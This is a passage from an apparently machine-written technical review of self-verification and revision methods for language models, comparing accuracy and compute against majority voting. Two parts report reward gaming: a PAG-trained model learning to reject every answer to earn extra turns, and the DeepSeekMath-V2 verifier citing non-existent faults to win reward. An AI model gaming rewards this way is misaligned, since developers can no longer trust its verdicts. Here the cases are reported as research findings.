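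PAG gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and each verdict a reward of 1 if it matches the truth. A negative verdict gives the model another turn in which to earn rewards, so if later rewards count towards earlier turns, a false negative verdict can increase the total. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model this way, it learned to call every answer wrong. The final method therefore credits each answer or verdict only with its own reward. It also scales the rewards for answers and verdicts separately and adds SCoRe's bonus. Together these two additions raised final accuracy by half a point, but neither helped alone.

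After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 34 percent of its wrong answers (the false acceptance rate, m) and rejected 9 percent of its right ones (the false rejection rate, f). Before training, it recognised 53 percent of its right answers and only 4 percent of its wrong ones. That is worse than guessing, so many of those verdicts were probably unreadable, and some of the improvement may come from learning the verdict format.

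On 500 MATH problems, 62.2 percent of PAG's first answers and 65.2 percent of its final answers were correct. With the same model, SCoRe scored 61.9 and 63.9 percent. Jiang and colleagues had to rebuild SCoRe because its code was not public, and their version did no better than plain training on two attempts, which scored 62.1 and 64.0 percent. SCoRe's extra steps had helped in the original tests, so the rebuilt version may understate the method's performance.

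PAG also scored higher than SCoRe with two other models, but there its lead came from better first answers. On Llama-3-8B, revision added 1.6 points in PAG and 3.2 in SCoRe. On Qwen2.5-7B, revision added an average of 2.0 points in PAG and 2.6 in SCoRe over four sets of problems.

Weak repair limits PAG more than weak detection does. Out of every 100 answers by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 38 were wrong, and the verifier flagged 25 of those. Fixing all 25 would have brought accuracy to about 87 percent. Actual accuracy was 65.2 percent, so the corrector repaired between 12 and 34 percent of the flagged errors, depending on how many correct answers it made wrong after the verifier flagged them. Allowing up to eight attempts helped a little more, but most of the gain came from the first revision.

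Better feedback might raise the repair rate. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a verifier that learns to imitate the feedback it gives when it can see a reference solution.

### Better first answers and better revisions

This training also improves first answers, so comparing final scores before and after training overstates what revision contributes. The table separates gains in first answers from gains due to revision, using percentages of problems solved. It includes SPOC, a method from *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). SPOC works much like PAG but produces the answer, verdict and any revision in one continuous output.

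| Method and model | Test | First answer before training | First answer after training | Final answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash | MATH | 52.6 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.0 Pro | HumanEval | 53.7 | 52.4 | 64.6 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 53.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 |
| PAG, Llama-3-8B | MATH | 28.7 | 35.1 | 36.7 |
| SPOC, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 52.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
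| SPOC, Llama-3.1-70B | MATH | 65.8 | 77.0 | 77.4 |
| SPOC, Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 75.6 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

On MATH, most of each gain came from better first answers. PAG's Qwen model improved by 12 points, 3 of them from revision. Llama-3.1-70B improved by 11.6 points, but only 0.4 came from revision, which corrected five answers and made three correct ones wrong. The exception is HumanEval, where SCoRe's first programs were slightly worse than before training and all of the improvement came from revising them.

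Learning to judge may be one reason why first answers improve. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions, with no reward for solving problems. Each batch held as many right solutions as wrong ones, so a model could not score well by always giving the same verdict. On six sets of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 21.7 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for a copy trained only to solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge solved 38.4 percent, compared with 38.9 percent for the copy trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens as that copy.

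Training to solve problems did not make the two smaller models better judges. The largest model became 4.4 points more accurate at judging another model's solutions after training only on solving, and 5.0 points more accurate after training on judging. Chen and colleagues report that the benefit runs in one direction, but this fits only the results for the two smaller models.

### Checking by solving again

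A model can check an answer by solving the problem a second time and comparing the results, or by testing the answer directly, for instance by substituting it into an equation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, found that models usually solve the problem again, even under instructions not to. They collected checks of both kinds and measured how well each judged a model's first answer to MATH problems. These are the error rates in percent:

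| Model | m, solving again | f, solving again | m, without solving | f, without solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 13 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2-7B | 33 | 10 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 9 | 32 | 17 |

Checking an answer by solving the problem again lets more wrong answers through, probably because the model repeats its own mistake. Checking without solving catches more errors but raises more false alarms. For a single gated round, solving again is better with all three models. With Qwen2.5-Math, it multiplies the ratio of repair to damage by 6.4, compared with 4.0 for checking without solving. In a loop that runs until acceptance, the lower m of checking without solving can be worth the extra revisions if the corrector rarely changes right answers to wrong ones.

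Ma and colleagues trained models to check and revise their answers in a loop, using checks that don't solve the problem again. Fine-tuning on about 3,100 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH from 51.0 to 81.6 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.4 percent. Fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions from a stronger reasoning model gave 80.2 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on this style of checking.

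### A verdict and a confidence at every turn

*SVR*, from July 2026, describes a model that also learns to state how sure it is. At each turn, Qwen3.5-2B writes a solution, a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure) and a confidence between 0 and 1. The loop stops if the verdict is "correct", the confidence is at least 0.85 and the output is complete. Otherwise the model revises, for up to ten turns. If no answer passes, the system returns the last one. The earlier system CoRefine also uses confidence to decide when to stop, but it has a separately trained controller, whereas SVR uses a single model.

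The next prompt contains the problem, a shortened copy of the last solution, the model's own verdict and confidence, and an instruction that depends on how the last attempt ended. If the verdict was "correct" but the confidence was too low, the model re-derives the step most likely to be wrong. If the verdict was "incorrect" or "unsure", the model looks for the error and writes a new solution. If the output ran out of space, the model starts again.

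The reward for the self-check has four parts. In these formulas c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- calibration: 0.5 × [1 − (c − y)²]
- overconfidence: −0.8c if the model calls a wrong answer correct
- error detection: +0.2 if it calls a wrong answer incorrect
- readiness to stop: +0.3c if it calls a right answer correct

A model scores −0.63 if it labels a wrong answer correct with confidence 0.9, and 0.70 if it labels that answer incorrect with confidence 0.1. For a right answer, the same two responses score 0.77 and 0.10. A false acceptance therefore lowers the score by about 1.3 points and a false rejection by about 0.7. The larger penalty for false acceptance suits a loop in which acceptance is final.

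The calibration term would reward the model for stating its confidence honestly, but the other reward terms distort this incentive. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model calls it correct, the stated confidence that maximises its expected reward is 2.1p − 0.8. With these weights, a model that maximised its reward would call an answer correct only when p was above about 0.78, and would then state a confidence of at least 0.83. Nearly every "correct" verdict would therefore pass the gate, whatever the threshold. Consistent with this, the model used between 2.85 and 3.15 turns on average at thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

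The model also earns rewards for its solutions, with up to 1 point for a right answer and a deduction for length. From the second turn on, it gains 0.3 for correcting a wrong answer or keeping a right one, loses 0.3 for leaving an answer wrong, and loses 0.8 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. During training the gate is off and every attempt runs for three turns, because the gate is unreliable early on and could end attempts too soon. The reward averages all three turns, but training updates the model only on the text of the third turn.

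### The gate against a fixed number of turns

The researchers trained separate versions of the model on GSM8K, on MATH and on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number built from three or four given ones. They then ran each version for ten turns on every test problem and compared the gate with stopping everywhere at the same turn. All figures are percentages except the number of turns:

| Test | Turn one | Turn ten | With the gate | Average turns with the gate | Stopped early on a wrong answer |
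|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.7 | 74.2 | 83.9 | 2.69 | 5.8 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.12 | 18.7 |
| MATH | 57.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 2.33 | 23.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 6.40 | 40.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 3.08 | 30.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.9 | 29.2 | 41.7 | 3.74 | 38.4 |
| MinervaMath | 40.1 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 1.56 | 53.3 |
| Average | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 2.99 | 29.9 |

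With the gate, the model averaged 56.3 percent in 2.99 turns. The best fixed number of turns was ten, which scored 45.0 percent, barely above the 44.9 percent after one turn. The gate also beat the best fixed number of turns on each of the seven tests.

This comparison probably overstates the gate's benefit, because training taught the model to produce verdicts that a gate could use but never directly adjusted its first-turn answers. Models trained for a fixed number of turns are a fairer comparison. A version of SVR trained to answer once averaged 47.1 percent, and Murphy, a separate multi-turn training method, reached 48.8 percent in ten turns. The gated model still scored 7.5 points higher than Murphy.

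On GSM8K, revising on a fixed schedule lost many right answers. A right answer appeared at some point in the ten turns for 92.5 percent of the questions, but only 73.6 percent of the answers at turn ten were right. The largest drop in accuracy, from 79.8 to 68.2 percent, came between turns one and two.

The gate recovered little of that potential on GSM8K, scoring 81.3 percent, only 1.5 points above turn one, because it accepted most first answers. The model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 50.5 percent of the time. On this test the gate helped mainly by preventing needless revision, which a developer could also do by returning the first answer.

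Countdown, where the model can check an equation by working it out, was much better suited to the method. Only 6 percent of the answers the model accepted early on Countdown were wrong, compared with more than half on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems. Across all seven tests, the loop stopped early on a wrong answer for 29.9 percent of questions, which accounts for about two-thirds of the final errors.

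The result of 56.3 percent is also somewhat lucky. It came from the best of ten thresholds, 0.85, while 0.80 and 0.90 gave 53.9 and 51.9 percent. More than half of the drop at 0.90 comes from five of the 30 problems on AIME 2026. Raising the threshold should never shorten a loop if the model's outputs stay the same, but the average number of turns sometimes fell, so the outputs must have varied between runs. Three separately trained copies averaged 55.6 percent at the 0.85 threshold.

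### Removing one part at a time

The researchers also retrained the model without individual parts of the method:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Average turns | Stopped early on a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.3 | 2.99 | 29.9 |
| No rewards for the self-check | 52.8 | 3.13 | 30.2 |
| No calibration reward | 53.6 | 3.11 | 33.8 |
| No overconfidence penalty | 51.8 | 3.07 | 33.8 |
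| No readiness reward | 49.4 | 3.83 | 28.6 |
| Verdict only | 52.9 | 2.99 | 32.3 |
| Confidence only | 48.2 | 5.99 | 20.4 |

Removing all four self-check rewards lowered the score by 3.5 points, less than removing only the overconfidence penalty or only the readiness reward did, so the rewards evidently depend on one another. Even without any reward for its verdicts, the gated model scored 4 points above Murphy, so much of the benefit seems to come from the gate itself. The differences between most of these versions are no larger than those between neighbouring thresholds, and the researchers did not test the error-detection reward separately.

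The readiness reward had the clearest effect. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.3 to 48.6 percent and the average number of turns rose from 1.12 to 5.75. The model no longer accepted its right answers with enough confidence, so the loop kept revising them. The overall rate of early stops on wrong answers fell slightly, so measuring only false acceptances would have suggested an improvement.

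The confidence-only version failed in a similar way. It stopped early on fewer wrong answers because it stopped early less often, and it scored lower despite taking twice as many turns.

### Compared with majority voting

*SVR* also compares the gated model with majority voting over answers from a copy of the model trained only to answer. Voting over five answers scored 52.9 percent and used 8,800 tokens per question, while voting over ten scored 56.4 percent and used 17,500. The gated model scored 56.3 percent with 8,560 tokens, matching the ten-answer vote with about half the tokens.

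The answers used for voting were fairly weak, scoring 42.7 percent individually. The single-turn version of SVR scored 47.1 percent and might have produced better votes, but the researchers did not test this. Answers for a vote can also be generated in parallel, unlike revisions.

For both SCoRe and PAG, combining revision with voting worked better than voting alone. With 32 solutions per problem, Kumar and colleagues gained 7.4 points by voting over 32 independent answers and 10.5 points by revising 16 answers once each and then voting. PAG needed about a quarter as many solutions as independent voting to reach the same accuracy, though that count excludes the text of its verdicts.

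### Larger models and tasks without known answers

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The main evidence on larger models comes from the SPOC results, where revision added almost nothing at that scale. The 70-billion-parameter models may have had fewer fixable errors left on MATH, and the result does not rule out larger gains on harder problems.

All of these methods also need a program that can check answers during training. Proof-writing systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2 have to train on grades for whole proofs instead, because a proof has no final number to check. For many other tasks, there may be no reliable grade.

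One alternative is to use the model's own verdicts in place of the known answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged each of its solutions several times and was trained to prefer those that passed to those that failed. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 31.0 percent to between 40.7 and 44.8 percent, depending on the procedure. Training with the true answers raised it to 53.3 percent.

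A 12-billion-parameter model almost closed that gap, scoring 52.8 percent with its own verdicts and 53.6 percent with the true answers, but a 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8 to 8.4 percent. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model must already be fairly accurate before its verdicts carry more signal than noise. Developers who lack known answers may need to start with a stronger model, because the smallest models' own verdicts are a poor substitute for a marking program.

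## Comparisons at equal cost: revise, sample again, or stop

Revising an answer takes more computation than answering once, and extra computation often raises accuracy however a system uses it. The simplest way to use it is to ask the same question several times and return the most common answer. A gain from revision over a single answer therefore means little until it is compared with independent answers that use the same computation, or with stopping, which might save that computation without losing accuracy. Earlier results are mixed. Self-revision with five calls scored below a vote over three answers in Huang and colleagues' tests, while the SVR model matched a ten-answer vote with half the tokens.

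### What a check may cost

A revision uses compute for the critique and the evaluator's verdict as well as the new answer. The model also has to process the question, the old answer and the critique again, and if every prompt contains the full history, this input grows each round. Waiting time grows too, because revisions have to run one after another.

Let a revision cost R, a check cost C, and let the evaluator flag a share φ of the answers. Revising everything costs R per question, and a gate costs C + φR. The gate is cheaper when

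C < (1 − φ)R

In the thousand-question example, the evaluator flagged 220 answers, or 22 percent, so checking every answer and revising only the flagged ones saves compute over revising them all if each check uses less than 78 percent of the compute of a revision. A small classifier easily stays under that limit, but a second model that solves the problem again before judging may not. With eight votes per answer, as in Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, each vote has to use less than about 10 percent of the compute of a revision.

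A loop that revises until the evaluator accepts the answer must also check every revised answer. In the example, the loop needed 385 revisions and 1,385 checks, so it uses less compute than revising every answer once only if a check takes under 44 percent of the compute of a revision.

Gating revisions always uses more compute than keeping every first answer. Tanveer's gated system used about five times as many tokens as a single answer, so its 12-point gain should be compared with the gain from a vote over about five answers.

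### Self-Refine against a vote

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran this comparison with small Qwen2.5 models on 150 GSM8K and 150 MATH problems. Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers per problem and drew smaller groups from them to plot a vote's accuracy against its cost. Each method then faced a vote that used the same number of generated tokens, critiques included. These are the scores for Self-Refine with three rounds, in percent:

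| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine used five to six times as many tokens as a single answer but scored the same in five of the six settings. It therefore trails voting mostly because voting improved on the single answer, rather than because revision lowered the score. The deficit against voting is statistically significant in three of the six settings after correction for the number of methods tested in each.

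Part of voting's advantage comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off some long MATH solutions. Voting can still produce an answer when a few samples are unfinished, which makes it less vulnerable to the limit than a single chain of revisions. On the 109 MATH problems where the 7B model produced a readable answer with every method and in every sample, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer clearly significant.

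Mirzaei also had each model pick the best of eight answers and compared its pick with the most common answer among the eight. The most common answer was more accurate by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the 1.5B model, and by 2.0 and 1.3 points with the 7B model. The 7B model's pick usually matched the most common answer. In the few cases where the two differed and only one was right, the model's pick was the right one 20 percent of the time on GSM8K and 33 percent on MATH. The gap would be wider if the comparison counted input tokens, because the model has to read all eight solutions before it picks one.

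Mirzaei also ran Reflexion with each model as its own evaluator. The 1.5B model labeled all 300 of its answers correct, so the gate never triggered a revision. The method looked good for the compute it used because it was generating only one answer per question. Mirzaei recommends that studies of adaptive methods report how often the adaptive part runs, which seems like the minimum for any study of gated revision.

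### A result in the other direction

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that revision beat voting in 43 of 45 settings. They gave five open models three, six or nine calls per question, either to vote among independent answers or to form a chain in which each call continued from the earlier ones. Given six calls per question on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7 percent with a chain and 30.0 percent with voting.

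A token limit probably explains much of this. Each call could produce at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. A chain can continue unfinished work in the next call, but an independent answer that gets cut off at the limit adds nothing to the vote. The advantage of chains averaged about 19 points on the two AIME sets and 4.5 points on GPQA, where an answer probably needs fewer tokens.

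Truncation may not fully explain the chain's lead. In a separate test on GPQA, Sharma and Chopra forced Qwen3-30B to use its full budget, and the chain still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points. However, the individual scores need some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 with six calls, the paper gives the chain 60.0 percent in one table and at most 50.0 percent in another. Independent answers scored 46.7 percent.

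If anything, Jin and colleagues' comparison with a 20-answer vote understates the benefit of revision. On AIME 2024, their gated system, CoRefine, used about as many tokens as four answers from DeepSeek-8B, so a vote using the same number of tokens would have had four answers instead of 20. They also tested a stronger vote that filters answers by confidence. It scored 91.3 percent, slightly more than CoRefine, but used only 36 percent fewer tokens than the plain vote, less than half of CoRefine's saving.

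### Revision training and question difficulty

An early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), found that the better choice depends on the question. The researchers trained Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers to MATH problems, using examples that placed up to four wrong answers before a right one. They favoured wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit a draft rather than start again.

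The trained model could produce chains of 64 revisions, and average accuracy rose gradually along the chain. But later revisions turned about 38 percent of right answers wrong. The training examples contained only wrong drafts, so the model had not been trained to leave a right one unchanged. Snell and colleagues therefore selected an answer from the whole chain, by vote or with a trained scorer. With this selection, a chain narrowly outperformed the same number of independent answers.

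Spending the whole budget on revision worked best for easy questions, while a mix of independent attempts and revisions worked best for hard ones. This is presumably because a first attempt at a hard question more often takes the wrong approach, and revising that attempt won't help. Choosing the mix by difficulty gave better results with 64 answers than picking the best of 256 independent ones.

That fourfold saving excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty. Snell and colleagues generated 2,048 answers to each question for that estimate, far more than the budget they were trying to allocate. They also counted answers rather than tokens, which leaves out the compute the model uses to reread up to four earlier answers before each revision. The finding about difficulty is still useful, but a deployed system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

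### Refining eight answers before voting

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, combine the two approaches. Their system samples eight answers, refines each one for four rounds and then takes a vote. In every round the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. These are average scores over five sets of mathematics problems, in percent:

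| Model | Vote over eight answers | Vote after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 25.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 24.9 |

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison holds the number of starting answers equal, but not the computation. Refinement takes 104 model calls per problem, and the plain vote takes eight. If sampling one answer takes an eighth as much computation as sampling eight, their published compute figures imply that refinement used about 6 times as much computation as the vote with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 20 to 35 times as much with the other three models. A vote using as much computation as refinement would have had about 50 to 270 answers, depending on the model.

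They argue that more samples would add little because the samples resemble one another. On AIME 2024, a program that grouped solutions with similar meanings found about 1.2 groups among two samples and only 2.5 among 32. This is a reason to expect diminishing returns, but a vote can succeed with little variety as long as the right answer is the most common one.

The largest gain also starts from a suspiciously low baseline. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4 percent with the plain vote to 58.0 percent with refinement. The instruction-tuned version of that model that Mirzaei tested scored 55.8 percent on a sample of the same problems with a 16-answer vote and no revision. A different version of the model or unreadable first answers could account for much of the difference.

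Bilal and colleagues tracked the majority vote after each round. The majority answer continued to change from wrong to right in later rounds, and changes from right to wrong stayed limited. Individual corrections were less reliable than the vote. For some models and rounds, the correction step made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, but this didn't show in the vote because the losses were scattered across different chains. In one geometry problem, a chain was right after its second and third rounds and wrong after its fourth, and the critique didn't catch the change, but five of the eight chains still ended on the right answer.

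More rounds did not reliably help. On the AMC set, where one problem is worth 2.5 points, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.0, 27.5, 32.5 and 27.5 percent with two, three, four and five rounds, respectively. Ministral-8B did best with two rounds.

The critique made a small difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0 percent on MATH with the critique and 55.6 percent when the corrector saw only the solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6 percent with it and 80.4 percent without. Most of the gain over the plain vote therefore came from reworking the solutions, although the critique took one of the three calls in every round.

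### Stopping inside one long trace

Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues measured what the extra text achieves in *First Try Matters* (2025). They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and had another model mark every point where a trace reached a candidate answer. People who checked a sample of these marks judged 94 percent of them correct.

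More than 90 percent of the later reflections left the candidate unchanged, and usually less than 2 percent turned a wrong candidate into a right one. The second figure understates the repair rate, because many candidates were already right. The text after the first candidate used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch, in which models wrote about as much after a first step that was already sufficient as after a wrong one.

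Kang and colleagues then tried stopping early. One small model detected candidate answers, and another determined from the question whether to stop at the first candidate or the third. With Qwen3-8B, this cut the reasoning by 24.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 81.8 percent. Always stopping at the first candidate cut the reasoning by 29.9 percent and lowered accuracy to 80.9 percent. The loss varied by dataset, with a 37.6 percent cut lowering accuracy by 1.4 points on MATH and a 21.7 percent cut lowering it by 5 points on AIME 2025.

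The later reflection therefore helps, but inefficiently. It raises the accuracy of a single trace from 81.8 to 84.7 percent, and three full traces take about as much compute as four shortened ones. For a system that votes over several traces, stopping early is worthwhile only if a vote over four shortened traces is more accurate than a vote over three full ones.

Stopping before the model has a candidate answer is riskier. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut reasoning traces at regular intervals to see when three models had settled on their final answer to puzzles with several valid solutions. Median commitment reached 90 percent only 40 to 80 percent of the way through the trace, depending on the model and puzzle size. It rose over much of the trace and jumped when the model tried its first concrete solution.

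The timing of abrupt shifts in a model's token probabilities may also help a stopping rule. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked these shifts in small models in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* and found that traces recovered more often from early shifts than from late ones of similar size. A late shift might therefore be a reason to start again, but the study only diagnoses failures and doesn't test any intervention.

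### Refining while the answer is being written

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise parts of their reasoning before finishing an answer. Their method, PASR, uses reinforcement learning with a reward that discourages needless revision. The reward depends on how the refined answer's quality compares with the average quality of several ordinary answers to the same question. The model gains 1 point if the refined answer is clearly better, loses 1 if it is clearly worse, and loses 0.5 if there is little difference.

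With training, Qwen3-8B's average score over ten tasks rose from 60.9 to 69.1, while using 41.6 percent fewer tokens than standard generation. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 55.9 to 61.7, with 8.4 percent more tokens. Prompting for the same behaviour without training lowered the averages to 51.4 for Qwen3-8B and 40.2 for Qwen2.5-7B.

A method that beats one ordinary answer with fewer tokens is worthwhile even if it doesn't beat a vote. It is less clear that refinement caused the gain, because the ordinary model had no extra training. A fair control would be a copy trained on the same questions without refinement. Half of Qwen2.5-7B's total gain also comes from one task, MMLU, where its score rose from 46 to 75 percent, and learning the answer format could produce a rise like that.

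Han and colleagues also report that PASR revised and corrected 235 of 267 wrong answers in a sample of 384, while leaving most correct answers unchanged. Those figures imply a final accuracy of around 90 percent, well above the measured averages, so the 235 probably includes answers that changed but were still wrong.

### When a revision is worth more than a fresh answer

Suppose a fresh answer to a question the model got wrong has a chance s of being right, and one revision costs as much as k fresh answers. If the evaluator can recognise a right answer, the fresh answers succeed with probability

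1 − (1 − s)^k

With s = 0.2 and k = 2, this is 36 percent, so revision has to repair more than 36 percent of such answers to be the better use of the money. The formula somewhat overestimates how well sampling does, because questions differ in difficulty and every fresh attempt fails on the hardest ones.

A revision can meet that standard when the draft contains work worth keeping, such as a long program with one failing function or a chain of reasoning that hit the length limit. A short arithmetic answer has little to reuse, and a draft built on the wrong approach may make it harder for the model to find a better one. This fits Snell and colleagues' finding that revision suits easy questions, and it may explain why Self-Refine gained nothing in Mirzaei's tests.

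Feedback can also make revising better than sampling again if it carries new information about the draft. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, naming the first error beat trying again in Blocksworld, but not in graph colouring. New information about the question is not enough, because a fresh answer can use it too, as fresh answers did with Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' retrieved passages.

Voting also works only when a program can compare the answers. Two good summaries of an article rarely match, so there is no majority, and the alternative to revision is a single sample or the one an evaluator prefers among several. Mirzaei expects self-criticism to work better on such tasks, since a critique can improve a text in many small ways but can only change a numerical answer to another number.

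## Reports from proof-writing systems at full scale

Mathematical proofs are another kind of text that a system can't choose by majority vote, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. Many proof-writing systems therefore rely on an evaluator and repeated revision. Since 2025, their developers have reported results on olympiad problems and open research questions, using stronger models and many more rounds of revision than most controlled experiments. These reports are good evidence of what such systems can solve when compute is barely limited, but weaker evidence about the gate, because the developers seldom test the system without the evaluator, give alternative methods the same compute, or measure how often the evaluator is wrong.

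### A bug report and five clean checks

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop entirely from prompts. They ran it on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that requires full proofs. The same model performs every step. It writes a solution under a prompt that prioritises rigour over the final answer, then reviews and improves its draft.

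The same model then receives a verifier prompt and, without fixing anything, checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The model classifies each problem as a critical error, such as an invalid inference, or as a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. An optional review removes mistaken findings from the report. The model revises the solution to address the remaining findings, and the verifier checks it again. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps having critical errors or major gaps.

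If the verifier's errors were independent, a verifier that misses a flaw 30 percent of the time would miss it in all five checks only 0.2 percent of the time. But if it also flags correct proofs 10 percent of the time, 41 percent of correct proofs would fail at least one of the five checks, so a step that removes false complaints helps. Shared blind spots remain a risk because the solver and the verifier are the same model. Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors, but this is an impression from long use, and they have no figures for it.

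The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper gives this as 85.7 percent, but five out of six is 83.3.) For comparison, Huang and Yang cite MathArena, an independent evaluation project, which had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick the best one. The models scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent that way, respectively.

MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 mathematics competition for university students, held after the code's release. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop scored 94.5 percent, enough for third place among 434 human participants, compared with 57.7 percent and 92nd place for the model alone. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because other people ran the test and nobody could have tuned the prompts to those problems.

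Neither comparison isolates the verifier's effect, because the loop also gives the model more thinking tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and its first attempts at the IMO problems almost always used them all. Each later call adds a new allowance, so the model can continue unfinished work, as it could in Sharma and Chopra's chains. The 32 solutions in MathArena's baseline use a lot of computation in total, but each has to fit within one allowance. Huang and Yang also repeated the whole procedure "some number of times" per problem, so it is unclear how much computation each solution took. A fairer control would give the solver the same number of extra calls without any bug reports.

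The loop failed to solve Problem 6 with any of the three models, even with more rounds. Gemini's proof depended on the false assumption that every tile in a grid lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares.

### Training a verifier and checking its complaints

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their proof generator tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof when given outside criticism, so it needed to get better at evaluating its own proofs.

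They trained the verifier first. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its grade was to theirs. But it could get the full reward by giving a bad proof a low grade and citing faults that didn't exist, which a corrector would then try to fix.

To close it, Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier to score whether the reported faults are real and justify the grade, and multiplied the first verifier's reward by that score. The average quality of the first verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the second verifier also measured that quality, so the first may have improved partly by learning to score well with it.

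The generator then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. If the output has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)q

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade, and q is the score for the quality of its self-assessment. A fundamentally flawed proof earns a reward of 0 if the generator grades it as perfect, and 0.24 if the generator acknowledges the flaws and describes them accurately. A perfect proof that the generator grades as perfect earns 1. The generator therefore gains some reward by assessing a flawed proof accurately, but much more by fixing it.

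In use, the generator revises its proof until it gives itself a perfect score or reaches the limit on attempts. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they raised the limit from one attempt to eight. As in Huang and Yang's loop, some of the gain may come from the extra tokens, because the model often could not finish a hard proof within the 128,000 tokens of a single attempt. Shao and colleagues graded the results with their own verifier, so the test would not detect any kind of fault that the verifier consistently misses.

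The hardest problems were given a much larger search, which starts with 64 proofs and 64 verifier reports on each. Every round takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its reports, preferably ones that found faults, and writes a revision for each pair. This produces 512 revisions per round, so a search that runs the maximum of 16 rounds generates more than 8,000 proofs of a single problem. The search stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. This rule needs a verifier that rarely rejects correct proofs. If the checks were independent and each had a 1.1 percent chance of rejecting a correct proof, that proof would have only about an even chance of passing all 64.

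Mathematicians graded the best proofs from this search. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the highest human score was 90, and it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. For every fully solved problem, the proof had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work. The evaluator seems to have agreed well with the experts, at least on the 24 problems in the three contests. But these results don't show how much revision contributed, because the search wasn't compared with one that used the same computation on fresh proofs.

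### Aletheia's errors and unanswered problems

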